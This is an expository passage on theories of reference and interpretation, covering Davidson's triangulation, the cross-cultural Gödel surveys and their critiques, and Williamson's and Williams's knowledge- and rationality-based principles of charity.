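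The sceptic can still put the worry differently. Perhaps most of my beliefs are true, but they are about electrodes and I don't know it. I would then be seriously ignorant of my situation, even though I was right about most things.

### The rabbit or the light

When a rabbit runs past and Kurt says "Kaninchen", the rabbit is only one of many causes of his remark. Light bounces off the rabbit, forms images on his retinas and sets off signals in his brain. Earlier, somebody left the hutch open. Fodor also had trouble with causes like these. Davidson said in 1983 that interpretation depends on the outside things a sentence is interpreted as being about. That doesn't tell us which cause to choose, because to apply it we would already have to know what the sentence is about.

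His later answer is what he calls triangulation, in which two creatures respond at the same time to a common distant stimulus and to each other's responses. Suppose the interpreter is standing across from Kurt, on the other side of the rabbit, so that light from its left flank reaches him and light from its right flank reaches her. She sees the rabbit, notices that Kurt has noticed something, and hears him say "Kaninchen". Kurt also sees her turn towards the rabbit. The light that reached each of them had no effect on the other, but the rabbit affected them both.

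Davidson means this as more than advice for the interpreter. He says that triangulation gives language its content, and is not a way of grasping a meaning that is already there. Eelink (2014) defends this claim in *Davidson on belief, truth, and the sceptic*. On Eelink's reading, if we had never communicated with anyone, and so never located with them what we were responding to, there would be no fact about what our beliefs were about. It follows that someone who had never communicated would have no beliefs.

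We can test triangulation by listing some causes of Kurt's remark and asking which of them also caused the interpreter's response.

| Cause of Kurt's remark | Did it also cause the interpreter's response? | Does triangulation exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| The light reaching Kurt's eyes | No | Yes |
| The images on Kurt's retinas | No | Yes |
| The rabbit | Yes | No |
| The present stage of the rabbit's life | Yes | No |
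| The person who left the hutch open | Yes | Only if we choose the nearest shared cause |

Triangulation therefore rules out the light and the retinal images, but it does not separate rabbits from rabbit-stages, because the two observers respond to both. Davidson could accept this, since he agreed with Quine that several interpretations may fit everything a speaker does.

The open hutch is more awkward, because the causes that two people share go back a very long way. Choosing the nearest one gives the wrong result when two people listen to a football match on one radio and both shout "Goal!" The nearest cause they share is the sound from the radio, but they are talking about something that happened at the stadium. Davidson can say that this isn't a basic case, since people learn about goals by watching football before they learn about them from broadcasts. But then we need to know which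 cases are basic, and defining them as those in which people are talking about the nearest shared cause would be circular.

It's also unclear why the second point of view has to belong to another person. Someone alone with a rabbit can walk round it, hear it chewing and touch its fur. These encounters produce very different stimulations, but the rabbit is common to all of them. So a solitary creature could apparently separate the rabbit from the light.

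Davidson had another reason for requiring a second person. He argued that having any thought requires the concept of objective truth, and that only creatures that communicate with others can have this concept. If two people respond differently to the same rabbit, they have reason to ask who is right. But a solitary creature that bites into a wax apple could also learn that things can differ from how they seem. Davidson concedes that his case for a close connection between language and thought is nothing like a proof.

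Even two creatures may not be enough. Two thermostats in one room could each respond to the temperature and to the other's clicks. They would meet the bare description of triangulation, but neither would have beliefs. Davidson would agree, because he thinks triangulation has to be "fully fleshed out" before it gives anything content, and the full version includes language. But if the full version includes meaningful language, it can't also be what first gives language its meaning. Davidson might answer that thought, language and triangulation develop together, and he does say that we have no good vocabulary for the stages between an infant's responses and a child's first beliefs.

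Triangulation also changes what Davidson should say about the brain in McGinn's example. If the brain has never communicated with anyone, it has no thoughts, so it is neither right nor wrong about the round red thing. If two brains share a computer and talk to each other through it, their shared causes lie in the computer, which leads again to the verdict that McGinn found absurd.

### Whether anyone could do it

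Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, a philosopher of language at Rutgers, doubted that radical interpretation was possible. In "Is Radical Interpretation Possible?" (1994), they pointed out that children learn languages and field linguists translate them, but neither starts with only a record of which sentences people hold true and when. A linguist assumes a great deal about human psychology and about what languages are like, and a child may be born with something equivalent. The success of children and linguists therefore doesn't show that an interpreter without this help would succeed. If she would fail, what people mean can't consist in what she would conclude.

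Davidson replied that he had never been describing how people actually come to understand one another. In an earlier statement of the point, quoted in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, he calls radical interpretation a "conceptual exercise". He hoped to reveal how a person's beliefs, desires and meanings depend on one another by showing how someone else could work them all out at once. A linguist's background knowledge may save her time, but it doesn't follow that the other evidence would have been insufficient without it.

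This is a fair reply to a charge of bad psychology. But Fodor and Lepore also asked why we should believe the evidence is sufficient. Davidson's interpreter needs charity to get from the evidence to meanings. If charity is an empirical assumption about human beings, like the linguist's other assumptions, then the interpreter isn't starting from scratch. Davidson therefore has to say that charity is part of what we mean by having beliefs, so that nobody could have beliefs without conforming to it.

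*The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* shows how much that claim adds. It describes a philosopher who thinks that beliefs are items passing across an inner stage. She could accept everything Davidson says about the interpreter's method, including the need to assume broad agreement, and still keep her theory of what beliefs are. A comfortable chair has to feel good to sit in, but it doesn't follow that all chairs do. Similarly, the beliefs of interpretable people may have to be largely true, but this applies to all believers only if they are all interpretable.

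So Davidson still needs the premise missing from his first argument for charity, that no thinker's beliefs could be hidden from every possible interpreter. McGinn rejected it. He thought someone could have beliefs without ever letting his experience shape them, though nobody could interpret him. Davidson simply asserted the contrary, writing that "what we could not interpret is not thought". The premise extends the causal rule from people whom somebody could understand to every thinker, so that every thinker's simplest beliefs are generally about their causes.

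In a 1992 book, Fodor and Lepore raised a separate objection to holism, the view that the meaning of each word depends on a speaker's other beliefs. Suppose one person thinks all elephants are grey, and another thinks some are brown. If everything they believe about elephants helps determine what they mean by "elephant", they seem to mean different things, so they can't really disagree.

Jackman answers with a comparison to school grades. A student's final grade depends on every exam and piece of homework, but one different mark needn't change it, and two students with different marks can get the same grade. Similarly, both sets of beliefs can pick out elephants. Causes make this easier to accept, since elephants cause both people's simplest remarks about elephants.

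### Getting causes out of charity

Davidson put a causal rule into the principle of charity. Two later philosophers argued that charity can give the results that made causal theories attractive without this addition. One of them was Koethe (1992). *And they ain't outside the head either* uses a variant of Putnam's Twin Earth to argue against the view that the history of a word's use fixes its reference, and against causal theories in particular. Koethe then argues that a properly formulated principle of charity can account for the intuitions that seemed to support causal theories.

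Two words with the same history of use but different referents would directly refute the historical view. Something besides history would have to distinguish them, and interpretation is a candidate. Koethe also applies his view to abstract objects. These are a promising case for an interpretationist, because the number seven doesn't cause anybody to say "seven", yet people seem to refer to it all the time.

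Jackman applies his weighted version of Wilson's principle to ordinary mistakes as well as to the Gödel case. Suppose a man walking down a street feels drops from an air conditioner and says "It's raining." If "rain" covered such drops, his remark would be true. But he is also committed to the claim that rain doesn't come from air conditioners, and he would give up the remark before that claim. So by the weighted principle, he was wrong.

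He says the same about an example from Tyler Burge, who argued that what a person's words mean depends partly on how the community uses them. A patient believes he has arthritis in his thigh, although arthritis affects only joints. We could make his belief true by taking "arthritis" to mean *tharthritis*, an invented word for a set of ailments that includes arthritis and the pain in his thigh. But suppose he hears a doctor say that calcium supplements promote arthritis, believes it, and accepts correction when she tells him that thighs can't get it. He is then committed to meaning by "arthritis" what doctors mean. He holds to this more firmly than to his belief about his thigh, so the community's usage matters because *he* gives it weight.

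To show that charity explains such verdicts rather than just reproducing them, Jackman must be able to find and weigh a speaker's commitments without first deciding what the speaker refers to. His test, which is what the speaker would give up if two commitments conflicted, partly meets this requirement. Davidson's 1983 version does worse, because it is simply an instruction to the interpreter to match the simplest beliefs with their causes. To derive that instruction from charity, he would have to show that people would otherwise make less sense to us. Jackman's argument about the cat on Earth-2 shows this for Kurt, but it is much less clear that it does so for the brain in the vat, since we can make sense of the brain as trusting a deceptive experience.

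We also need cases in which the causes are the same but the commitments differ. Suppose that two villages drink from one river and inherited the word "water" from the same ancestors, and that every child in both villages learned it intending to use it as the elders did. But the villages' attitudes have come to differ. If a traveller explained the chemistry of XYZ to people in the first village, they would say that it only looks like water. People in the second would say that there are evidently two kinds of water, and they would still say so after learning everything about both liquids.

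On Jackman's view, "water" now applies to XYZ in the second village but not in the first. On Kripke's simple chain account, it refers to the same thing in both, because the first naming and the chain of intentions are the same. If we agree with Jackman, commitments can affect reference even when the chain is the same, so charity explains something that the chain can't. If we think the second village would be wrong about XYZ, then most people may have the commitments that Jackman cites in the Gödel case only because they already know how names work. The second village's use of the word seems hard to fault, since its people would know all the chemistry and still see no reason to change it. A causal theorist can say that they have given an old word a new meaning, but would then have to explain when they did so, since nobody meant to.

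## Experiments on names whose descriptions fit someone else, from 2004

Philosophers had mostly relied on their own verdicts about imagined cases like that of the two villages. Kripke's story about Gödel and Schmidt is easier to put to the public. With most names, the person who fits what speakers believe is also the person at the start of the name's causal chain, so asking whom a speaker means doesn't show whether the description or the chain matters. In Kripke's story, Schmidt fits the description and Gödel is at the start of the chain. People who answer that the speaker means Schmidt are apparently going by the description, as in Wilson's count, while those who answer Gödel are apparently going by the chain.

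### Rutgers and Hong Kong

In *Semantics, cross-cultural style*, Machery, Mallon and colleagues (2004) gave four stories in English to undergraduates at Rutgers University in New Jersey and at the University of Hong Kong. The final sample had 31 Western and 41 Chinese participants. The researchers expected the groups to differ because psychologists had found that East Asians were more inclined to classify things by similarity, and Westerners by causes.

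Two of the stories followed the Gödel case. In one, a student called John knows of Gödel only as the author of a proof that Gödel in fact stole. Participants had to say whether John uses the name "Gödel" to talk about the person who really discovered the proof or the person who claimed credit for it. In the other, a Hong Kong student called Ivy knows of Tsu Ch'ung Chih only as the astronomer who first worked out the times of the solstices, a result he had in fact stolen from a colleague.

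The other two were modelled on Kripke's example of the prophet Jonah, in which nobody fits the description. In one, German students learn that Attila drove out the Romans and founded Germany. The legend grew from stories about a peaceful Polish nobleman called Raditra. Participants had to say whether a student who repeats it is talking about Raditra or about a fictional person.

Each causal answer earned one point, so a participant could score from 0 to 2 on each pair of stories. On the Gödel pair, the Western average was 1.13 and the Chinese average 0.63, meaning about 57 per cent of Western answers and 32 per cent of Chinese answers were causal. On the Jonah pair, the Western average was 1.23 and the Chinese average 1.32, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

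Machery and colleagues suggest that the Jonah stories may have been too long and complicated. Or perhaps both groups thought it uncharitable to say the student wasn't talking about anyone. If so, some participants chose the "causal" answer for a charitable reason, and their answers are no evidence against charity.

Mallon, Machery and colleagues concluded that philosophers can't assume everyone shares their intuitions about reference. In *Against Arguments from Reference*, they went further and advised philosophers to stop drawing conclusions about other subjects from theories of reference.

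### Does the difference replicate?

A meta-analysis by van Dongen, Colombo and colleagues (2021) combined 13 studies with 4,691 participants. On Gödel stories that kept to the original design, Westerners gave the causal answer 55 per cent of the time and East Asians 36 per cent. Westerners were 1.36 times as likely to give it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.20 to 1.54.

Individual studies varied a good deal around that average. The expected ratio for a new study of the same kind ranged from 1.03 to 1.80, so it isn't surprising that one recent replication failed to find the effect. When the meta-analysis included every story and wording, the ratio fell to 1.18, and the expected range for a new study (0.96 to 1.44) included 1, which would mean no difference. Differences in design explained much of the variation between studies, but no single design difference explained it in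 both groups.

The difference may begin early. *What is in a name* (2018) tested young children in both cultures with simpler tasks that didn't involve counterfactual reasoning, and claims to have found the difference among them too.

The Western figure is at least as troubling for Kripke as the difference between cultures. He thought it obvious that we don't refer to Schmidt, but Westerners split almost evenly on the original question. Either many speakers use names in a way he didn't expect, or the question doesn't measure how they use them.

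### What "talking about" means

John believes he is talking about the man who proved the theorem, so a participant who takes the question to be about John's belief may choose the real discoverer, whatever she thinks about how names refer. *Reference in the Land of the Rising Sun* (Sytsma, Livengood and colleagues, 2014) reports that Sytsma and Livengood tested this possibility in 2011 and found that the ambiguity affected Westerners' answers.

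Devitt and Porot (2018), in *The Reference of Proper Names*, report that when Sytsma and Livengood asked 73 participants how they had understood the question, 44 said it was about whom John *thinks* he is talking about. In Sytsma and Livengood's research, the original question drew 39.4 per cent causal answers, while a version that made the narrator's point of view clear drew 73.8 per cent. The meta-analysis also found more causal answers in both groups with the clearer wording, and a slightly smaller difference between the groups, though only six stories had used that wording.

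A second ambiguity is between the person John has in mind and the person the name refers to. These differ when, for example, someone sees Smith across a field, mistakes him for Jones and says, "Jones is raking the leaves." Devitt and Porot don't think this ambiguity explains the results, because people assume that a speaker means whoever the name refers to unless there is some sign of a mix-up. In 2015, Machery and two colleagues published research meant to deal with this ambiguity, in which 73.9 per cent of the answers to one version of the Gödel story were causal.

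Genoveva Martí objected in 2009 that the survey measured how participants think reference works, whereas a theory of reference has to explain how they use names. People can use names well and still be wrong about how names work. She suggested a story in which John instead learns of the fraud and exclaims that Gödel was a thief and a liar. A participant who replies, "He's right, Gödel was a thief," has used the name for the man who stole the proof, without having to judge what it refers to.

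Devitt and Porot agree that usage is the better evidence, but they think Martí misdescribed the survey. Participants had to say whom John was talking about, not *why* he was talking about that person, and someone can answer the first question without any theory.

### Asking for truth values

Edouard Machery, Christopher Olivola and Molly de Blanc responded to Martí in 2009 with a study in India, Mongolia and France. In the study, Ivy says, "Tsu Ch'ung Chih was a great astronomer," and participants, who know that the famous man was a fraud, decide whether her claim is true or false. They should answer "false" if they take the name to refer to him and "true" if they take it to refer to the real discoverer.

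About a third answered "true" in each country. Other participants, asked whom Ivy was talking about, showed a similar pattern. The researchers concluded that people's opinions about reference match their use of names, and that both vary.

Martí replied that participants were still judging Ivy's use of the name, not using it themselves. Devitt and Porot argue that a participant who calls Ivy's claim true has asserted what she takes Ivy to have said, just as I in effect say that snow is white if you say "snow is white" and I answer "that's true". They still consider it an imperfect test of usage, because it gives participants Ivy's words instead of letting them choose their own.

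Vignolo and Domaneschi, in *Referential intuitions are still problematic*, checked whether people who answer "true" use the name for the discoverer. They gave 103 Italian students a Gödel story in which a student called Mary says that Gödel was a great logician. The participants had to imagine that Mary had asked them to write Gödel's biography, then choose whose life to write about and whether to call the book *The Biography of Gödel* or *The Biography of Schmidt*.

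On the first question, 34.95 per cent answered "true", much as in the earlier study. But about two thirds of these students then wrote about the thief and put Gödel's name on the cover. Only about one in six wrote about the real discoverer and called him Gödel.

Vignolo and Domaneschi suggest that a student may think Mary has the discoverer in mind and has got his name wrong. Her remark then seems true to the student, even though the student wouldn't use the name that way. Another possible explanation is that some students thought a man could steal a theorem and still be a great logician. On either explanation, answering "true" is poor evidence that a student uses the name for whoever fits the description.

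### Asking people to use the name

Devitt and Porot removed a bias from the Tsu Ch'ung Chih story, then asked participants to write something about the person in it. The original story had already used the name for the thief, because it told participants to suppose that Tsu Ch'ung Chih hadn't made the discovery. The new version introduces "a man called 'Tsu Ch'ung Chih'" and afterwards avoids the name.

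The researchers then asked American participants what they thought of Tsu Ch'ung Chih. Of the 20 usable responses, 19 fitted the causal account, typically because the participant condemned him for the theft. In a Jonah-style story, schoolchildren learn that Ambiorix fought the Romans, but he was in fact an admired leader who never fought them. The researchers asked what history books should now say about him, and in all 14 usable responses participants treated him as a real person.

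A descriptivist can object that participants had just learned a new description, "the man who stole the discovery", and perhaps used the name for whoever fitted it. To test this, Devitt and Porot asked other participants what they would say to someone from Hong Kong, who would know only the old story. This time 89 per cent of the 19 usable responses fitted the causal account.

These are large majorities in very small samples. The researchers also discarded responses they couldn't classify, including 8 of the 27 in the Hong Kong test. The participants were all American, so the results don't show that people elsewhere use names the same way.

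Forced-choice questions in the same research also produced mostly causal answers. When Devitt and Porot asked whom "Tsu Ch'ung Chih" refers to, 80 per cent of the answers were causal, and 90 per cent were in a repeat. Their pilot study, whose wording differed in two apparently trivial ways, had produced only 53 per cent. They were surprised by the difference, couldn't explain it, and concluded that such questions are unreliable.

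### The same stories without names

In *Semantics, Cross-Category Style*, Toorman and Haukioja suspect a deeper fault in all these stories. Participants read that Gödel stole the proof, so those who choose the thief may just be repeating what they read. The researchers tested this by replacing the names with words for tools and games.

In one version, students in Hong Kong hear that a "magnometer" measures magnetic fields, but these instruments can't do that and actually measure the spectrum of light. Participants judge whether it is true that a magnometer is an instrument that can measure the spectrum of light, and "true" counts as the causal answer. Toorman and Haukioja think a tool's purpose determines what its name applies to, so few people should answer "true" if the stories worked as intended.

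Many did. The researchers then ran a larger experiment with British participants, 1,043 of whom passed an attention check. Each read one story. The table shows the percentage of causal answers for names and for tools.

| Story | Name | Tool word |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel, from the 2004 survey | 74 | 49 |
| A dog race, from the research with children | 75 | 61 |
| Tsu Ch'ung Chih, where "false" is the causal answer | 95 | 67 |
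| Tsu Ch'ung Chih, where "true" is the causal answer | 84 | 69 |
| Ambiorix, where "false" is the causal answer | 71 | 82 |
| Ambiorix, where "true" is the causal answer | 86 | 96 |

Toorman and Haukioja argue that these stories have never measured what they were supposed to. The Ambiorix results support them, since tool words drew at least as many causal answers as names did. The Gödel results are less clear. Names drew 25 percentage points more causal answers than tool words, a statistically significant difference, and 49 per cent is about what guessing would produce. A causal theorist could also reject Toorman and Haukioja's assumption about how tool words work. But the experiment shows that a high percentage of causal answers alone is weak evidence for a causal account of names.

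The same worry applies to Devitt and Porot's production tests, although Toorman and Haukioja didn't repeat those. A participant who has read about a theft may call the man a thief because the story describes him that way. The instruction to address someone from Hong Kong deals with the objection about a new description, but it doesn't prevent participants from repeating the story's wording.

### Could both answers be right?

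In *Ambiguous Reference*, Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon treat the split in responses as evidence that words for natural kinds, such as animals and substances, can have either a causal or a descriptive reading, depending on the conversation. One example is the catoblepas, a beast that old writers described as a bull with a head too heavy to lift. No animal fits the description, but the reports probably came from sightings of wildebeest. People tended to deny that catoblepas exist but to accept that catoblepas are wildebeest. Because wildebeest exist, these responses can't both be right on a single reading of the word.

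People may accept the second sentence only as a loose way of saying that wildebeest inspired the stories. Someone who says that mermaids were really manatees needn't think that "mermaid" refers to manatees. Also, the proposal concerns words for kinds, and extending it to names takes a further argument.

Devitt and Porot object that ambiguity could explain why people use a name differently in different contexts, but not why they disagree in the same one. This seems to overlook that an ambiguous word can divide people within a single context. If someone says only "She walked to the bank", some listeners will think of money and others of a river. An ambiguous name could divide participants in the same way if the story didn't favour either reading. Devitt and Porot also object that positing two conventions for every name is unattractive, and their production tests found little variation that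 would need explaining.

### From answers to reference

Even a perfect survey would mainly show how people interpret names. To conclude anything about what fixes reference, we need a further premise. One option is that speakers' practice determines what a name refers to, which would make evidence about usage directly relevant. Another is that competent speakers have special insight into reference. Devitt rejects this second premise. He thinks intuitions about reference are quick opinions like any others, and that they count as evidence only as far as usage shows them to be reliable.

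Some philosophers, including Devitt, give more weight to experts' intuitions. Machery (2012) examines this defence critically in *Expertise and Intuitions about Reference*. He and his colleagues had already suggested that philosophical training might reinforce Kripke's verdict rather than improve judgement.

In *Semantic intuitions, conceptual analysis, and cross-cultural variation*, Jackman (2009) argues that the survey results don't undermine the traditional method, and that people's underlying intuitions about reference may be more universal than they look. His weighted version of charity can also accommodate either answer, depending on whether John would rather give up his belief about the proof or his link to his teachers.

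Participants learn from the 2004 story only that John has heard one thing about Gödel, so they have to guess the rest, including which he would give up. Two people who followed the same rule could therefore disagree about John because they imagined him differently.

Devitt and Porot's participants used the name themselves, so they didn't have to imagine anyone's commitments. In about 36 of the 39 usable responses to the two production tests about Tsu Ch'ung Chih, participants still used the name for the man in the lessons after the story revealed the theft. Both Jackman and a causal theorist can explain this. If the other three participants meant to use the name for whoever made the discovery, the two views differ over them. Jackman could say they succeeded, while a causal theorist would have to say they were wrong about the man in the lessons or had started using his name for somebody else.

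## From true belief to knowledge and rationality, from 2004

In 2004, the Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson proposed a principle of charity that gives Kripke's answer about Gödel without mentioning causes. A truth-maximising interpreter looks for the interpretation on which a person has the most true beliefs, whereas Williamson's interpreter looks for the one on which she has the most knowledge. Robert Williams of the University of Leeds later argued for the interpretation on which she is most rational. A lucky guess can be a true belief, but it isn't knowledge and usually isn't rational.

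### Oases and panel shows

Williamson came to the subject through scepticism. Some philosophers deny that there are mountains, and he wanted a general reason to expect ordinary beliefs to be true. Siantonas explains that Williamson first considered evolution. Suppose one of our ancestors correctly believes that there is an oasis to the north and wants to reach it. He walks north, drinks and survives. Now suppose he believes instead that the BBC is filming *Question Time*, a political panel show, to the north. He wants to be in the audience and thinks that taking a drink shows he is ready to ask a question, so he too walks north, drinks and survives.

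We can do the same with all his beliefs and desires, much as Putnam did with words, by pairing every thought about oases with one about panel shows. Natural selection would then favour the strange beliefs as much as the sensible ones. But our ancestors plainly had no beliefs about *Question Time*, so something besides survival must connect what people think about with where they are.

A causal theorist will say that *Question Time* had never affected these people. Williamson gave two reasons why this answer is not enough. First, numbers don't affect anybody, yet we have beliefs about them. Second, many things affect us without becoming the subject of our thoughts. A picture of an Alpine valley on a computer screen gives us thoughts about the valley, but not about the glaciers that carved it or the liquid crystals that display it, although all three helped to cause what we see. Williamson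 also rejected truth-maximising charity, because he thought it possible to be wrong on a huge scale, as a brain that surgeons moved to a vat last night would be.

### The man who reads faces

Williamson's main example concerns guesses about a stranger. In Siantonas's version, a man thinks he can read life stories from faces. He looks at a woman called Elsie and thinks, "She's dark-haired, a nurse, and of mixed Greek and British ancestry." Only the first part is true of Elsie, but by chance all of it is true of Imogen, who is standing behind Elsie where he can't see her.

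If he is thinking about Imogen, he has three true beliefs and no knowledge, since he has no way of finding out anything about her. If he is thinking about Elsie, two of his beliefs are false, but he knows that she is dark-haired because he can see her hair. He is obviously thinking about Elsie, so an interpreter who counts knowledge will choose correctly, while one who counts truths will choose Imogen.

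The same reasoning applies to Petra. All four of her opinions about "Gödel" are true of Schmidt, but her teachers had no knowledge of Schmidt to pass on. If she is thinking about Gödel, she at least knows that he was a man and worked in Vienna.

Grandy had said that Paul, at the party, couldn't be thinking about the philosopher in the garden because he had no causal connection to him. Adding a detail to the new example shows why that explanation is incomplete. Suppose Imogen once assisted at an operation on Elsie's face and so helped to shape the features that prompt the man's guesses. She is then among the causes of his beliefs, but he still isn't thinking about her. Williamson can explain this, because her part in the operation gives the man no way of knowing anything about her.

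Causal links are therefore again part of the account, as part of what it takes to know about someone. The man knows the colour of Elsie's hair because light from it reaches his eyes. Causal theorists have always had to say which causal links are of the right kind, and Williamson answers that they are the ones that provide knowledge. This helps only if we can recognise those links without first deciding whom the man is thinking about. Williamson doesn't define knowledge in a way that would let us do so. He thinks knowledge is more basic than belief or justification, and that we should explain other things in terms of it. So he turns the causal theorist's hardest question into a question about knowledge, which he leaves unanswered.

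The move still has an advantage, because his rule also covers cases with no causal link. Siantonas names the next child to be born into the British line of succession "Princeling". Princeling has not yet affected anybody, but we already know a few things about Princeling and seem able to think about him or her. The rule also covers numbers, since we know, for example, that seven is prime.

Williamson has to explain how people can have false beliefs if the correct interpretation gives them as much knowledge as possible. Suppose Tom says that all bloofs are verns, that all verns are miggles, and that some bloofs are not miggles. If an interpreter could give "bloof" a new meaning in each sentence, she could match all three sentences with things Tom knows. But the word has to make the same contribution each time, so at least one of the sentences is false. The same requirement stopped Quine's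 translator from explaining away every contradiction. Siantonas argues that concepts also have to make the same contribution each time, and that this is how an interpretation that maximizes knowledge can still leave room for error.

### Thinking about someone without knowing anything

The rule can produce ties. In an example from Michael Martin, Lucy sees two identical pink sweets and thinks of the one on the left, "That's pink." She has no other thoughts about either sweet. She would know that the sweet was pink whichever one she meant, so we can't work out which one she meant by counting knowledge. Williamson replied that some process in her brain has picked out the left sweet. If she went on to form more beliefs about "that", they would come from the left sweet and she would know them to be true. He thinks reference is a natural relation that wouldn't switch from one sweet to the other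 between such similar situations, so she is already thinking about the left one.

Aidan McGlynn gives a more difficult example. Lucy has taken a drug that makes her seem to see several people, but only Helen is really there. Lucy happens to attend to the experience Helen is causing, and thinks, "She is tall, she is freckled, she has green eyes." This is all true of Helen. McGlynn holds that Lucy is thinking about Helen but doesn't know any of it, because she could easily have attended to a hallucination instead and formed a similar but false belief. Philosophers call such a belief unsafe, and many think that knowledge has to be safe.

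Williamson's reply to Martin would also give the right answer here, because Lucy would know that Helen was freckled if the drug wore off. McGlynn admits that he has no counterexample to this extended rule, but he thinks knowledge no longer explains anything in it. If Lucy is already thinking about Helen, of course she is in a position to learn about her. The possible knowledge may result from the reference, and we could explain the reference by the light that Helen reflects.

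Siantonas answers by comparing Lucy with the man who reads faces. That man could also walk round the corner and learn about Imogen. But he would then open a new mental file, meaning a collection of beliefs he takes to be about one thing, whereas Lucy would keep adding to the file she already has. This distinguishes the two cases, but it is less clear that knowledge explains the difference. Lucy would presumably keep her file because the information in it comes from Helen, which is close to what Evans said about names.

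Siantonas himself raises a further problem. Suppose a stronger drug also cuts off Lucy's visual system from her eyes, and one of her hallucinations happens to look like Helen. She would not be thinking about Helen. But if what she would know without the drug determines whom she is thinking about in the first case, it's hard to see why it doesn't in the second. The obvious difference is that Helen no longer affects what Lucy seems to see. A causal theorist can simply cite this difference, but Williamson needs to explain why it makes the relevant knowledge more remote.

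### First functions, then reasons

Williams gave causes a definite place in his theory. Williams (2021), in *The Metaphysics of Representation*, summarises his 2020 book of the same name. The first step of his theory uses functions to explain the contents of perception and action, and the second uses rationality to explain the contents of beliefs and desires. (Public language comes last, and gets its content from thought by convention.)

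Williams illustrates the first step with a thermostat. Inside it, a metal strip bends by different amounts at different temperatures. A particular bend represents a particular range of temperatures because its function in the thermostat is to be produced by temperatures in that range. Similarly, a state of someone's visual system represents something red and round if its function is to be produced by red, round things. Williams takes this account from Neander and adapts it to action. A state that controls movement represents the movement it has the function of producing.

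Millikan and Papineau would explain beliefs by a more elaborate appeal to functions. Williams appeals to functions only for perception and action, because a belief can be false, or a desire unsatisfied, even when everything is working. For example, Sally has good evidence that her garden wall will still be standing tomorrow, but it falls down overnight. Harry wants world peace and doesn't get it, but only because he has so little influence.

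In the second step, an interpreter assigns contents to the states that lie between perception and action. The correct interpretation is the one that makes the person most rational, given what she perceives and what she is disposed to do. Pautz's review, *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, gives an example. Somebody throws a rock at Sally and she dodges it. We would say that she believed the rock was coming towards her and wanted to avoid it. But perhaps she believed it was flying away from her, wanted it to hit her, and thought that stepping aside would magically make it turn round.

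These strange attitudes explain why Sally moved, and they satisfy structural rationality, which requires only that a person's attitudes be consistent and that she take the means to her ends. But *substantive* rationality also requires her to believe and want what she has reason to, and her attitudes fail that test. She could see the rock approaching, and she had no reason to want a head injury.

### Karl's bubble

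Williams (2016), in *Representational Scepticism*, uses what he calls the bubble puzzle to argue that we can't manage with structural rationality alone, even if we consider everything a person would do in every situation. Lewis had sketched the puzzle in his reply to Putnam, but hardly anybody had taken it up.

Karl sees a pile of banknotes on the far end of a seesaw. If he hits the near end, the notes will fly up and he can catch them. He hits it. On the ordinary interpretation, he believes that he lives in a normal world and wants to be rich in it. On the bubble interpretation, he believes that things behave normally inside a bubble around him and that there is nothing outside it. He wants to be rich in a world like that, and doesn't care whether he would be rich in a normal one.

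We can put numbers on the two interpretations. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1.

| Possibility | Ordinary credence | Ordinary value | Bubble credence | Bubble value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal world, Karl hits the seesaw and is rich | 0.49 | 10 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Normal world, he doesn't hit it and is poor | 0.49 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Bubble world, he hits it and is rich | 0.01 | 0 | 0.49 | 10 |
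| Bubble world, he doesn't hit it and is poor | 0.01 | 0 | 0.49 | 0 |

If we weight the outcomes by their probability given that Karl hits the seesaw, hitting it has an expected utility of (0.49 × 10 + 0.01 × 0) ÷ 0.50 = 9.8 on the ordinary interpretation. The expected utility is also 9.8 on the bubble interpretation, and doing nothing has a value of 0 on both. So both interpretations explain why Karl hit the seesaw.

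The proof that this works in general starts by dividing the possibilities into groups. Two possibilities belong to the same group if nothing Karl could perceive or do would distinguish them. The first and third rows are in one group, for instance, because Karl does and sees the same things in both. His choices depend only on each group's total credence and average value. The interpreter can therefore rearrange credences and values within a group without changing his choices, as long as she keeps the group's total and average the same. New evidence never separates members of a group, so the totals and averages still match after he learns something. She therefore can't determine which arrangement is correct from any choice Karl would ever make.

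In his sketch, Lewis exchanged possibilities one pair at a time. Williams shows that this fails on causal decision theory, the theory of rational choice that Lewis accepted. On that theory, Karl weights what hitting the seesaw would achieve in each kind of world by how likely that kind of world is, whatever he does. On the ordinary interpretation, the value of hitting it is 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 0 = 9.8. If we exchange only the first and third rows, a normal world and a bubble world become equally likely, and the value falls to 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5. Karl would then prefer a guaranteed 7 to hitting the seesaw, which he wouldn't on the ordinary interpretation. But if we exchange both pairs of rows, as in the table, the value is 9.8 again. The puzzle therefore survives if we exchange whole kinds of world.

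The size of the bubble depends on what counts as perceiving something. In a windowless room it might reach only to the walls. If Karl can literally see the stars, the bubble is enormous, but there is still something beyond it. Unless a further constraint rules out the bubble interpretation, there is no fact about whether Karl thinks the universe continues past the bubble's edge. Williams finds this plainly unacceptable.

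In 2016, he left open which further constraint was best, but by 2020 he had decided on substantive rationality. All Karl's experience of travel gives him reason to expect more world beyond the places he has seen, and no reason to expect nothing there. The bubble interpretation is wrong because it makes him badly unreasonable for no gain.

This commits Williams to a strong claim about reasons. Siantonas points out that an interpreter might also say that Karl has no opinion about what lies outside the bubble. Williams can exclude this only if it is irrational for Karl to suspend judgement about an outside world, not merely permissible for him to believe in one. Not all philosophers who think we can answer the sceptic think it would be unreasonable to remain undecided.

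### Reasons as an ingredient

Williams's theory includes facts about when beliefs and actions are justified, which he calls a "new basic ingredient". As Pautz notes, he doesn't try to reduce these facts to physical ones. Fodor would have considered the theory incomplete without that reduction.

The theory would be circular if what Karl has reason to believe depended on what he already believes. Williams can largely avoid this, because the facts he needs are general ones, such as that footprints are evidence of a walker, which would be true whatever Karl thought about footprints. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's objection that charitable interpreters with different outlooks will reach different results also has less force. According to Williams, there are facts about what is reasonable, and an interpreter with odd standards is mistaken about them. But on this theory, somebody who doubts that there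 are such facts also has to doubt that anyone has definite beliefs.

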